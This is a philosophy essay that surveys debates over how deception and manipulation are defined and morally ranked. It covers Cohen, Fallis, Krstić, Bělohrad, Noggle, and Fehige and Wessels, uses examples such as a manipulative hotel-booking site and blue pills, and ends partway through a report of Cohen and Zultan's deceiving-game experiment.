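Fallis argues that the kind of manipulation Cohen describes is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially in the digital world, and uses this to object to Cohen's moral ranking of deception and manipulation. An imaginary hotel-booking site shows how the evidence account would classify some familiar techniques.

The site claims that only two rooms are left at a hotel with forty empty ones. This is a lie, and on all the accounts it deceives visitors who believe it. The site also lists hotels in order of the commission they pay. It does not call this a ranking by quality, but visitors assume that the top hotels are the best. On Cohen's account, we would have to decide whether the order of a list conveys the proposition that the first hotel is better than the second. The evidence account raises the simpler question of whether visitors treat a hotel's position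 as a sign of its quality. Many do, because so many lists work that way. If the site is counting on this, it deceives them.

Other techniques would be manipulation on the evidence account. Suppose the site puts its favourite hotels on a warm yellow background, and this makes visitors think that the rooms are larger. Visitors do not regard yellow as a sign of a large room, so the colour causes their false belief without being a reason for it.

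Some cases fall in between. A website for a beach next to a motorway might call it "the quietest beach in Spain" on every page, and by the tenth page visitors find the slogan familiar and accept it. If they accept it because the site says so, the site has deceived them. If they accept it only because they have seen it so often, the repetition has worked more like the yellow background. Visitors would struggle to say which had happened, and the site's owners would have even less idea. So evidence gives a clear principle, but it would be hard to apply to a real website.

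### Does the causing definition survive?

Both Cohen and Fallis think that the causing definition is too broad. Krstić disagrees in a short article from 2024, which the PhilPeople directory of philosophers' work lists among Krstić's publications. The article concerns an argument for the view that some manipulations intended to cause false beliefs are not deceptive. In its strongest version, according to Krstić, the argument relies on two claims:

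1. If an act compromises the victim's reasoning, it is manipulative but not deceptive.
2. If an act exposes the victim to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief, it is deceptive but not manipulative.

If the first claim is true, someone who intentionally causes a false belief by compromising the victim's reasoning has not deceived the victim, so the causing definition is wrong. Krstić rejects this argument and adds that its failure matters because the causing definition fits our most basic intuitions about deception.

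An act that does both things shows the weakness of the argument. Suppose a man selling a restaurant keeps the buyer in a meeting until two in the morning and then shows her forged accounts. The forgery is good enough to justify her belief that the restaurant makes a profit. She is also so tired that she forgets the questions she had planned to ask, ones that would have exposed the forgery. The first claim implies that the seller has not deceived her, while the second implies that he has. At least one of the claims must therefore be false, and it is probably the first, because tiring out the buyer does not make the forged accounts any less deceptive.

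The first claim could be limited to acts that compromise the victim's reasoning without giving her misleading evidence. That removes the contradiction, but the claim now depends entirely on the absence of such evidence, and a defender of the causing definition will ask why that absence should matter. As with killing, a difference in method does not show that only one method counts.

So the contrast between compromised reasoning and misleading evidence is not enough to refute the causing definition. But the brain surgery case remains a separate objection. If intentionally causing a false belief is always deception, then the neurosurgeon deceived Ben about vampires, even though Ben asked for the operation.

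Someone defending the definition could argue that a belief has to respond to evidence, at least a little, and that the operation gave Ben something more like a phobia than a belief. That might be true of a crude operation. But suppose Ben wakes up convinced, then reads about vampires, weighs what he reads in the normal way and gradually changes his mind. It would be hard to deny that his original conviction was a belief.

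Another option is to say that the surgeon did not cause the belief in the right way. Philosophers of action already exclude some strange causal routes from intentional action. If a man plans to shoot his uncle, and is so nervous about it that he runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he has not killed his uncle intentionally. But the surgeon's plan went as intended, so the definition would need a special restriction for this case. The most natural one is that the deceiver must work through evidence, and a defender who adds that restriction concedes the main point to Fallis and Mahon.

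The remaining option is to accept that the surgeon deceived Ben and distrust our intuitions about such a rare case. This is consistent, but it weakens any defense of the definition that relies on its fit with our intuitions. The surgery case therefore remains a better argument for requiring evidence than anything in Cohen's contrast between form and content.

### Fireflies

Krstić no longer thinks that deception is best understood as manipulation. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić says that the book was originally going to defend that idea, but that two articles, one by Fallis on disinformation and one by Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte on the functions of deceptive states, persuaded Krstić to change the plan. In a paper on biological deception, Krstić also gives a practical reason for the change, which is that manipulation still has no satisfactory definition.

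On the functional account, something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, and a deception takes place when it succeeds in misleading. The standard example is a predatory firefly. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and a *Photinus* female on the ground flashes back if she is ready to mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate this reply and eat the males it attracts.

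The predator presumably has no idea that she is misleading anyone. Her flashing evolved because it brought her ancestors food by misleading males. Krstić distinguishes the result of this behaviour, which is a meal, from its function, which is to mislead. The distinction comes from the philosopher Justin Garson's theory that a trait's function is, roughly, the most immediate effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, has favoured it. For example, a heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a beneficial result.

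Most philosophers require deception to involve an intention to mislead, in order to exclude mistakes and accidents. The philosopher Alfred Mele once mistakenly told his son that some keys were on Mele's desk. Mele counted this as unintentional deception, but Krstić says that Mele only misled his son by mistake. Telling people where you think their keys are has the function of informing them, so the functional account can exclude Mele's error without requiring an intention, while still allowing that fireflies can deceive.

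It also does not require deceivers to say or signal anything false. Krstić argues that in some cases the deceiver sends no signal at all. A human example might be someone who takes down the sign for a side road so that visitors drive past and conclude that there is no turning. It would be a stretch to call the missing sign a signal, but removing it misleads the visitors, as intended.

### Belladonna

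Krstić thinks people can resemble the firefly. Women in Renaissance Venice used extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils, because people considered large, dark eyes beautiful. Krstić cites modern research in which people's pupils grew largest when they looked at someone they found sexually stimulating, and men were most attracted to women with large pupils. Krstić's explanation is that belladonna made women more attractive by giving a false impression that they were aroused.

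The women could not have known this. They wanted to look beautiful and thought that large pupils were beautiful in themselves. Krstić therefore calls them "deceptive", because the function of what they did was to mislead, but not "deceitful", because they did not intend to mislead anyone. This doesn't contradict the 2024 defence of the causing definition, which concerns whether intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception, while the belladonna case is supposed to show that the intention is not necessary.

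This example is less convincing than the firefly. A man could find a woman more attractive because her pupils are large without believing, even vaguely, that she is aroused. The research on pupils may explain why men came to have this preference, but it doesn't show that each man who has it is mistaken about something.

It is also unclear which effect is the function. If a function is the most immediate effect, belladonna's function seems to be to widen the pupils, and any misleading comes later. Krstić can avoid this by treating the widening of the pupils as the behaviour itself and asking what that does. But then the verdict depends on how we describe the behaviour, and the comparison with the heart gives us no way to choose a description. The firefly raises this problem less, because misleading the male is the first thing her flash does to him.

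### What the functional account says about the pill

According to Krstić, behaviour can also get its function from an intention. A lie about a dead uncle's fortune has the function of misleading because the liar intends it to mislead, even if nobody has told that lie before. In Cohen's example, the company makes its pill blue so that customers will falsely believe it is stronger. On the functional account, the colour therefore has the function of misleading, and because it succeeds, the company has deceived its customers. The causing definition also counts this as deception, but Cohen does not.

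The functional account also agrees with the causing definition about surgery. If a surgeon operates on Ben to give him a false belief, the operation's function is to mislead, and it works, so both count it as deception. The functional account could avoid this verdict by requiring that the victim be misled through something they treat as a sign. The firefly would still count, since the male responds to the flash as he would to a flash from a *Photinus* female. But this requirement would also exclude the pill for any customer who merely finds blue soothing. The account would then agree with an evidence-based one about the pill and differ mainly in not requiring an intention.

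Dropping that requirement matters if nobody at the company had any view about why blue pills sell. Suppose the company tries ten colours and keeps the one that sells best, which turns out to be blue, without asking why. This process selects blue for its effect on customers. If blue sold more because customers wrongly took the pills to be stronger, then on Krstić's account its function is to mislead, and the pills are deceptive although nobody meant to mislead anyone. The pills are not deceptive if blue sold more because it looks nice in a bathroom cabinet. The imaginary booking site could choose the order of its hotels in the same way, with software that tries thousands of versions of a page and keeps the ones that bring in the most bookings. By the causing definition, such a page would not deceive anybody, because no one intended visitors to believe anything false.

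## Is all deception manipulation, or all manipulation deception?

Philosophers have defended three views of how deception and manipulation are related. Radim Bělohrad argues that all manipulation is deception. Robert Noggle treats all deception as manipulation, as do Krstić and Saville, who equate deception with covert manipulation. In a 2023 paper, Cohen argues that some acts are both, but that each can occur without the other.

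If Bělohrad is right, the company that makes blue pills cannot manipulate its customers without deceiving them. On Noggle's view, the company could manipulate them without deceiving them, but showing that an act is manipulative would never be a reason to think it isn't deception.

### Hidden intentions

Bělohrad's argument is about what manipulators hide. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Bělohrad writes that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Cohen reconstructs the argument in two premises:

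1. All manipulators hide their true intentions.
2. Hiding one's intentions gives the other person false beliefs about one's state of mind, and this is deception.

It follows that all manipulation is deception.

Cohen argues against the first premise with cases of open manipulation. When a daughter makes a trivial decision about her own life, her mother asks how she can "do this to me" after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but it still works. In another case, Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her something he would rather keep secret. Samson knows why she is wearing it and usually tells her.

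Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through manipulation, but says what matters is whether manipulators could be open about their intentions. A mother who announced that she was about to make her daughter feel guilty would probably spoil the effect. But an attempt to deceive someone counts as deception only if it succeeds. Even if the mother is pretending to be more hurt than she is, the daughter doesn't believe her, so the mother has manipulated her without deceiving her. Bělohrad could make the weaker claim that manipulators always try to deceive, but Delilah doesn't seem to be trying, since she knows that Samson understands the robe.

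Cohen also offers the open-label placebo, a pill that a doctor tells the patient contains no active drug, and cites growing evidence that such pills work. This is an odd example of manipulation, because the patient knows what the pill is and why the doctor prescribed it, and can benefit without misjudging anything. *An Elusive Concept* has a better example. Someone asks to go first in the queue for a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". Cohen reports that this works as well as claiming to be in a rush. The reason is empty, because everyone in the queue has to make copies, but it is true, and the speaker's aim is obvious.

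Bělohrad's other defence is to reclassify open manipulation as coercion, on the grounds that people who see what is happening and still give in must have been unable to resist. Cohen points out that nobody could escape blame for adultery by showing that the seduction was obvious. Cohen also describes a woman who seduces her husband to keep him at home. He realises this and starts pretending he needs to go out, and she sees through him and carries on. It would be absurd to say these two are coercing each other.

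So not all manipulation is deception. But this gives little support to Cohen's original distinction, which concerns people who intentionally cause false beliefs. The daughter and Samson acquire no false beliefs, so the causing definition doesn't count them as deceived either.

One case in *An Elusive Concept* comes closer. An employee reports a blunder to a manager who will immediately suspect a colleague, Yvonne. The employee wants the manager to be angry with Yvonne, so the employee waits a few sentences before naming the real culprit. By then the manager is furious with Yvonne and cannot quite get over it. Cohen says this would not normally be deception, because the employee reports everything accurately. But the employee deliberately let the manager go on thinking Yvonne was to blame. Carson's version of the causing definition covers making people persist in a false belief, so on that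 version the employee arguably deceived the manager for half a minute, though not for as long as the anger lasted, since anger is not a belief.

### Does Nicole deceive Isaac?

Cohen uses a kinder case against the second premise. Isaac has recovered quite well from a stroke, but his remaining disability makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry. She knocks on his door instead and says, "I really need a new shelf, and I remember you are..." Before she can finish, Isaac suggests taking measurements. Nicole has given up a shelf from her favourite shop, but she is happy to have made him feel useful.

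Cohen says that Nicole manipulates Isaac by playing on his pride and his fondness for her, but does not deceive him. She needed a shelf and said so. Cohen accepts that she intentionally gave Isaac a false belief, since Isaac thinks she came to get help when she really came to give it. But Cohen argues that neighbours don't expect each other to reveal such motives, and that requiring them to would make it harder to help people without hurting their self-respect.

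That is a good reason to think Nicole did nothing wrong, but people can deceive others for good reasons. As Cohen describes the case, she deceived Isaac by the causing definition, and probably by Cohen's stricter standard too. If a neighbour says she needs a shelf and then brings up your carpentry, you will take her to mean she needs you to build it. Nicole didn't need Isaac to build one, because she was on her way to the shop. Her remark carried a false implicature, much as Mary's remark about Valentino did.

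Nicole's plan also depends on Isaac's mistake. She can make him feel needed only if he believes that she needs him, whereas the drug company doesn't care what its customers think about its motives as long as they buy the pills. The case would be different if she had wanted one of his shelves anyway and was glad of the chance to cheer him up. Then he would be right that she wanted his help, and just wouldn't know her other reason.

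The second premise is still false, because people can hide an intention without causing any belief about it. Suppose a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level so that more people will take it. Diners who never wonder why it is there are ignorant of the manager's motive, but they have no false belief about it. If the manager is manipulating them, as Klenk suggests in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the manipulation involves a hidden intention but no deception.

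Hiding a motive can deceive people only about that motive, so Bělohrad's argument cannot settle whether the blue pill deceives customers about its strength.

### Noggle's three levers

The opposite view, that all deception is manipulation, follows from one of the best-known theories of manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes manipulators as adjusting other people's "psychological levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion. At their ideal settings, beliefs are true and people attend to the relevant ones, desires match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to move their levers away from what the manipulator thinks are the ideal settings.

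This covers a wide range of tactics. It is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, but Hansel sulks so that she will give his wish for Chinese food more weight than it deserves. In a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation (Noggle, revised 2026) calls the trickery account, liars are manipulators because they try to move someone's beliefs away from the truth. In versions like Noggle's, deception is the special case of manipulation in which the trick produces a faulty belief.

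Noggle also seems to count more acts as deception than Cohen does. Noggle calls lying "direct deception" and then discusses ways to deceive without asserting anything false, such as flooding people with so much irrelevant information that they cannot concentrate on what matters. The surgeon with the forty-page leaflet does something like this. Cohen says that this kind of surgeon only manipulates, but on Noggle's account the surgeon apparently also deceives.

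Klenk objects to the trickery account with the case of a politician who cares nothing for the environment but wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters have good beliefs about the environment, yet the politician seems to have manipulated them. If so, people can manipulate others without tricking them in Noggle's sense. But this doesn't show that people can deceive others without manipulating them, and Klenk's own theory makes that hard to do. On this theory, manipulators are negligent because they don't choose their method of influence to reveal reasons to the other person, and nobody chooses a lie for that purpose.

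### The storyteller and the grumpy man

To refute Noggle's view, Cohen needs cases of deception without manipulation. If deception can be unintentional, there are many such cases, because manipulation seems to require some intention to influence. Cohen also offers two cases that don't depend on this minority view of deception.

Larry lies constantly because he enjoys making up beautiful stories. His listeners expect the truth and his stories are believable, but he doesn't care how they affect anyone. Cohen says Larry deceives his listeners because he knowingly tells them falsehoods when they are entitled to expect the truth. But Larry does not manipulate them, Cohen says, because he does not intend to influence them.

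But if Larry doesn't intend his listeners to believe anything, he doesn't deceive them under the causing definition, which requires an intention to cause a false belief, or under Cohen's 2018 definition, which requires "intentionally misleading" people. Larry foresees that they will believe him, but people can foresee something without intending it, as dentists do with the noise of a drill.

Larry may be a better example of lying without intending to deceive. Stokke (2016), in *Lies, Harm, and Practical Interests*, argues that lying need not involve an intention to deceive, contrary to the traditional definition. On Stokke's view, Larry can be a liar even if he does not care whether anyone believes him.

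A listener who missed a train because of one of Larry's stories would surely complain of being deceived. This may be because it is hard to believe that Larry is really so indifferent to being believed. Most people who like telling tall stories as fact enjoy being believed, since otherwise they could tell them as fiction. If Larry does want people to believe him, he intends to influence them, and Cohen's reason for saying that Larry doesn't manipulate them no longer applies. *An Elusive Concept* argues for the same conclusion without using the Larry example.

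In one example, Smith wakes up in a terrible mood and is waiting to cross a road when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. He knows the answer but expects that giving it might lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on. Smith intends the passer-by to believe him. Cohen says that Smith has lied and deceived but has not manipulated anyone.

Cohen notes that people describe manipulators as pushing buttons or pulling strings, which suggests that manipulators get inside the victim's head and use the victim in some scheme. Smith does not fit this description, because he only wants the passer-by to go away and has no further use for him. Cohen suggests that a crude lie is more like coercion than manipulation, since it resembles forcibly turning someone's head so that they cannot see something.

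Cohen says that Smith pays no attention to the passer-by's mind, but Smith lies because he predicts that an honest answer would invite a second question and that "No clue!" would not. The prediction is easy, but so is the mother's prediction that her daughter will feel guilty. Plenty of manipulation takes little skill, so the simplicity of Smith's lie doesn't show that it isn't manipulation.

Cohen's verdict fits ordinary speech. If asked whether Smith manipulated the passer-by, most people would probably say, "No, he just lied." Cohen admits that this kind of argument is suggestive but not decisive. Noggle can accept it, having invited readers who don't share the relevant intuitions to treat "manipulation" as a technical term for whatever the cases have in common. Smith's lie shows that this term covers more than the everyday word, but that gives Noggle no reason to stop using the technical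 term.

### Feeding someone a falsehood and steering them

Cohen's contrast between the content and the form of judgment raises two questions about any act. Did it convey a falsehood, and did it compromise the other person's judgment? The answers are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Compromises judgment | Leaves judgment sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Conveys a falsehood** | Showing forged accounts to an exhausted buyer at two in the morning | Saying "No clue!" |
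| **Conveys no falsehood** | Making a house smell of pine | Giving honest directions |

One act can be both manipulation and deception, as with the forged accounts, so showing that someone manipulated a victim doesn't show that they didn't deceive the victim. Cohen's verdict on the blue pill must therefore rest entirely on the claim that the colour conveys no falsehood. The verdict on the seller who invented a king's offer also becomes harder to defend, because signs of manipulation no longer count against deception.

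The double bluff doesn't fit the table. Pavel conveyed no falsehood and Trofim may have reasoned well, so Pavel falls in the same cell as someone giving honest directions. But Cohen (2023) counts double bluffing as both deceptive and manipulative.

Cohen suggests that false implicatures are a better model of manipulative deception than lies are, because people who deceive without lying have to plan how their victims will interpret them. Mary, for example, must predict what John will read into her remark about Valentino's illness, whereas a liar only has to say something false.

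This is a different idea of manipulation from the one in the table. Mary steers John's interpretation, but she doesn't compromise his judgment, since he interprets her as any sensible person would. Honest speakers often do the same. A host who says "It's getting late" expects the guests to work out that they should leave, and nobody would call this tampering with their minds. Many liars also plan carefully. The house seller with the imaginary surveyor had to choose a valuation the buyer would find believable. So we learn little about whether someone manipulated a listener from knowing whether they lied or implied something false.

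### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen's 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, replaces the 2018 working definition with a two-part theory. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that argument and other kinds of influence are too entangled for us to identify manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion. On this view, we call an influence manipulation when we see it as similar to operating a machine, a metaphor Cohen calls "mechanification".

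The other part explains what makes us see an influence this way. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten criteria, none of them necessary:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
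- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little people would expect to be influenced in that situation

The more criteria an act meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

The blue pill meets many of the criteria on this list. The company exploits a common association for its own profit and doesn't tell customers what it is doing. Smith's lie meets fewer, but he does hide the truth for his own convenience, and people asking for directions don't expect a lie. That makes him look like a weak example of a manipulator, while Cohen claims he is not one at all. Cohen could reply that the perception determines whether someone is a manipulator, and that nobody sees Smith as operating a machine.

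None of the ten criteria concerns whether the influencer conveyed a falsehood. A false belief might count as an effect on the target, but so might a bad mood. The theory helps to judge how manipulative the blue pill is, but not whether it is also deceptive.

One of Cohen's new examples is a bigger problem for the 2018 distinction. A shrewd beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to set his children a good example. He gives, in keeping with his own values. Cohen says the beggar manipulated the father, although nothing went wrong with the father's beliefs, desires or emotions.

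If that is right, manipulation need not interfere with the form of judgment, though such interference was supposed to distinguish it from deception. Cohen could limit the 2018 claim to manipulators who cause false beliefs, which would exclude the father's case because he acquires none. But Trofim does acquire a false belief, and his judgment may have been as sound as the father's.

Noggle has also revised the trickery account, in the 2025 book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "Mistake Account" says that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty mental state, as before, or an akratic choice, meaning one made against one's own better judgment. Including akratic choices is meant to cover pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging may have no faulty beliefs but may still do what they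 know they shouldn't.

Cohen doubts that pressure always works this way. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, two parents are discussing whether to go camping when one calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent has been manipulated, but makes no mistake in deciding that a wet weekend in a tent is better than disappointing them.

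Whoever is right about the camping trip, the Mistake Account treats deception much as its predecessor did. A false belief is a mistake, so anyone who deliberately causes one, including Smith, is a manipulator. All five house sellers are manipulators too, from the one who drugged the coffee to the one who invented a king, because each got the buyer to make a mistake about the price. The account doesn't determine which of them also deceived the buyer.

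## Is deceiving worse than manipulating?

In the 2018 paper, Cohen claims that deceiving people is normally worse than manipulating them into false beliefs. Cohen calls deception a pro tanto wrong, meaning a wrong that other considerations may outweigh. Lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding may be right, but only because the lie could save a life. Cohen thinks manipulation, by contrast, often needs no justification.

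Philosophers have more often drawn a moral line between lying and other kinds of deception. Cohen takes no side on that distinction, but proposes that the clearest moral line is between deception and manipulation.

### Negative and positive duties

Cohen's argument has three premises:

1. The duty not to deceive is a duty not to communicate falsehoods. It is a negative duty, which people fulfil by refraining from doing something.
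2. The duty not to manipulate people into false beliefs would be a duty to ensure that they judge soundly what we communicate. It is a positive duty, which people fulfil by doing something.
3. Positive duties are less stringent than negative ones, or are not duties at all.

If all three premises are true, misleading manipulation is less wrong than deception and may not be wrong at all. The third is plausible as a general rule, since most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out. Cohen allows for exceptions that depend on what people owe each other. A surgeon, for example, has a strict positive duty to make sure a patient understands the risks of an operation.

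Cohen also warns that philosophers have abused this distinction. On one reading of Augustine and Kant, only lying violates a negative duty, and people who mislead others with true statements merely fail to help them avoid a mistake. By that standard, Mary did little wrong when she misled John about Valentino. Cohen rejects this view because the rules about what a remark implies are as much a part of language as the rules about what it states.

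But the second premise contains a similar mistake. To avoid manipulating the buyer, the seller of the pine-scented house only has to leave the scent in the cupboard. Making sure the buyer values the house correctly would take much more, such as paying for an independent valuation, and a seller who doesn't do that has not manipulated anyone. On Cohen's own account, manipulators "interfere" with people's judgment, and a duty not to interfere is clearly a negative duty. Describing the seller as failing to help the buyer judge well is like describing Mary as failing to help John interpret her.

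The blue pill is a better case for Cohen. A pill must have some colour, so the company cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing. But it can avoid choosing a colour in order to mislead people. If it had chosen blue because blue dye was cheapest, customers might have made the same mistake, but the company would not have manipulated them. So the company could still have a negative duty, though one that restricts its reasons for choosing a colour and not the colours it may use. Some philosophers doubt that a bad reason can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. If they are right, the company may have done nothing wrong, but not because its duty was positive.

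### How innocent is everyday manipulation?

Cohen supports the argument with claims about ordinary life. People smile to put others at ease, keep their thoughts to themselves and wait for a good moment to ask a favour. The sociologist Erving Goffman described social life as a kind of theatre in which people manage the impressions they make. If this is even partly true, Cohen says, manipulation is built into normal social interaction. Someone who never manipulated anyone would be helpless and unbearably candid. Manipulation also protects privacy by keeping people from knowing each other's thoughts.

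Cohen therefore agrees with the philosopher Marcia Baron, who writes that some manipulation "not only is not wrong but is not even regrettable". Baron thinks harmless manipulation shades into perfectly appropriate behaviour more smoothly than harmless deception does.

This may be true of manipulation in general, but most of these examples don't involve false beliefs. An employee who waits until after lunch to ask for a day off doesn't mislead the boss about anything. This is innocent, but that doesn't show that it is innocent to make a buyer overvalue a house.

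When everyday manipulation does cause false beliefs, it often looks like deception. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen describes an ordinary morning full of manipulation. You text a colleague a "somewhat more dramatic description" of why you are late, so that she won't feel slighted, and you give a grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. The text exaggerates, so it presumably conveys a falsehood. The smile may convey that you are pleased to see the landlord, much as packing a suitcase conveys that you are going on a journey. If so, both are deceptions by Cohen's own definition, and they seem no worse than the other manipulations in the story. Cohen could reply that nobody takes a polite smile as a sign of real pleasure. But then the smile causes no false belief, so it has no bearing on manipulation that does.

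In a more useful example from the same morning, Cohen says that toothpaste contains titanium dioxide, an inert white substance whose only purpose is to make people subconsciously believe that the paste will clean their teeth well. This resembles the blue pill and is hard to get upset about, but so would be a small lie about toothpaste. To compare the two kinds of act fairly, we have to keep the stakes the same.

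Suppose two sellers each get 50,000 too much for a house, one by using pine scent and the other by inventing a surveyor's valuation. Many people would think the second seller behaved worse, which supports Cohen's ranking. One explanation is that the second buyer relied on the seller's word and the seller betrayed that trust. This explanation doesn't depend on the difference between positive and negative duties.

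Manipulating someone into a false belief isn't always less wrong than deceiving them. Suppose a son wants his forgetful father's house. He waits until his father is exhausted, then reads him an accurate contract so quickly that his father thinks he is lending the house instead of giving it away. The son has told him nothing false, so on Cohen's account this is manipulation and not deception. I doubt anyone would think better of the son for avoiding a lie, since he exploited his father's trust and confusion.

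### Would the internet be a moral improvement?

Fallis objects that if deception were morally worse than misleading manipulation, much of what happens on the internet, where such manipulation is common, would be morally better than old-fashioned deception. Fallis finds this very hard to believe.

Suppose the imaginary hotel-booking site stops lying about how many rooms are left and instead relies on the yellow background that makes rooms seem larger. Visitors still pay the same inflated prices for the same small rooms, and they would probably not feel that the site was treating them any better.

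Cohen could accept that the change is an improvement, but only a small one, just as a burglar who picks locks instead of breaking windows does slightly less harm but still steals. The ranking concerns what is normally worse, other things being equal, so it doesn't imply that a website used by millions does less wrong than one person telling a lie. Fallis's objection therefore doesn't refute the ranking, but it does show that the ranking could be true and still be a poor guide to which practices deserve the most concern.

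The objection is also separate from the dispute about definitions. Fallis's evidence-based definition also distinguishes deception from misleading manipulation, but it is no reason to think that manipulators do less wrong than deceivers.

### The harm of having a false belief

Another reason to doubt the ranking is that a false belief may be bad for the person who has it, however they came by it. Fehige and Wessels (2019) defend this view in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* and deliberately set aside how one person misleads another.

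They start from the theory that people's welfare consists in having their desires fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled if what the person wants is the case, whether or not they find out. For example, a dying novelist makes you promise to get her book published. If you break the promise after her death, she will never feel disappointed, but on this theory you have still frustrated her desire and made her life go worse.

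Fehige and Wessels then point out that most people, most of the time, want not to have false beliefs, and want this for its own sake, even when they aren't thinking about it. When someone with this desire acquires a false belief, the belief itself frustrates the desire. This is a small harm in itself, separate from any harm the belief causes later, such as paying too much for a house. If people have a duty not to harm others, there is something wrong with causing the belief, though other considerations may outweigh this.

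The argument works without the whole theory, as long as frustrating people's desires is one way to harm them and there is some duty not to harm people.

If the buyers in the two house sales both want to avoid being mistaken, the pine scent and the invented surveyor harm them in the same way. Deceiving the buyer could still be worse overall, because a lie may also betray trust. But the seller who used the scent would still need to justify it, which would count against Cohen's claim that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong.

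The view also gives a sensible account of Nicole, who asked Isaac for a shelf to make him feel useful. Isaac presumably would rather not be wrong about why she came, but he may want much more to feel useful, and in that case Nicole did the right thing. Baron might say that she had nothing to justify, while Fehige and Wessels would say that she had a little to justify and more than enough justification for it.

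A critic might object that this makes respect for truth depend on what people happen to want. If a customer does not care which tranquilizer is stronger, a false belief about it does not harm her in this way. Fehige and Wessels accept this consequence, and say that valuing truth regardless of anyone's desires or welfare would turn it into an idol. They also sketch an argument that everyone with a false belief must want not to have it, roughly because beliefs by nature tend to track the truth and such a tendency amounts to a desire. But they do not defend that argument, and their main point does not depend on it.

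A more serious limitation is that a false belief does the same harm when someone causes it by accident. The view therefore explains the harm of being misled better than it explains why people resent those who mislead them on purpose.

On advertising, Fehige and Wessels point out that people can be wrong about what they want, and may then spend years pursuing things that don't satisfy them. They think large sectors of the economy make money by deceiving people about their desires. A false belief about one's own desires could do far more damage than most lies, whether Cohen would call the advertisement behind it deceptive or only manipulative.

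### Is implying a falsehood worse than lying?

Most philosophers who compare lying with implying something false think that lying is worse. Cohen (2023) suggests that implying might be worse, at least in some cases, because it "adds the wrongness of manipulation to that of deception". Cohen thinks that Mary, unlike a typical liar, had to plan how John would interpret her.

The philosopher Clea Rees gives a different reason for the same ranking. According to Cohen, Rees argues that a lie betrays only the listener's trust in what people assert, while a false implicature betrays a wider trust that also covers what they imply. This reason doesn't depend on manipulation, so it would apply even if Mary had answered without planning anything.

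I find neither reason very persuasive. After John discovers what Mary did, he can still ask her a direct question and have some confidence in the answer, but he could not if she had lied. So a lie seems to damage his trust more in one respect, even if the implicature betrays a wider kind of trust. Cohen's reason depends on Mary having manipulated John, which is doubtful because she did nothing to impair his judgment.

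Cohen's suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper. If manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, it is unclear how it could make a deception more wrong. Both claims could still be true, because something can make an act worse without being wrong by itself. Shouting is not wrong in general, but shouting an insult may be worse than muttering it. Cohen would still have to explain why manipulation makes deception worse when it is often harmless on its own.

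In 2018 Cohen wrote that manipulation is "emphatically not" pro tanto wrong. Cohen is more cautious in the 2023 paper, saying that the debate remains open and that most thinkers assume manipulation is pro tanto wrong. Since deception and manipulation can each occur without the other, Cohen concludes that philosophers must judge them separately.

Cohen even describes a way manipulation could be worse than deception. Todd Long argues that people who act on false information can still be morally responsible for what they do, while people whose psychological mechanisms are controlled by someone else are not. Cohen says that when preserving someone's responsibility matters a great deal, deceiving them might be permissible as long as it does not also manipulate them. But this would hardly apply to pine scent, because it leaves buyers as responsible for their offers as they were before.

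### The Deceiving Game

Cohen has also worked with the economist Ro'i Zultan to compare lying with other deception experimentally. In *The Deceiving Game* (Cohen and Zultan 2021), people played a game in which one player, the consultant, could profit by misleading another, the investor.

The investor had 100 points and chose how many to put into a project that would either return 250% or lose the whole investment. The consultant earned as many points as the investor put in, and so always wanted a large investment. A computer chose at random between a blue urn, which held three blue balls and two orange ones, and an orange urn, which held two blue balls and three orange ones. The project succeeded only if the computer had chosen the blue urn.

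The consultant saw one blue ball and one orange ball from the chosen urn, plus a third drawn at random from the remaining three. In the blue urn, two of those three were blue, so a consultant who saw two blue balls and one orange should have put the probability of success at two-thirds. A consultant who saw two orange balls and one blue should have put it at one-third, and had a reason to hide this.

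Cohen and Zultan randomly assigned each player to one of three versions of the game:

- In the lying version, the consultant told the investor either "I saw two blue balls" or "I saw two orange balls".
- In the implying version, the choice was between "I saw blue" and "I saw orange". Both were always true, but "I saw blue" suggested that most of the balls were blue.
- In the non-verbal version, the consultant could place a five-point bet on the blue urn, which the investor would see.

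In the first experiment, 139 economics students each made decisions in both roles. The table shows how many of them misled the investor after seeing mostly orange balls, and how much more investors put in after a message favouring blue than after one favouring orange.

| Version | Consultants who deceived | Extra investment |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 30.5 points |
| Implying | 24 of 47 (51.1%) | 39.3 points |
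| Non-verbal | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 30.7 points |

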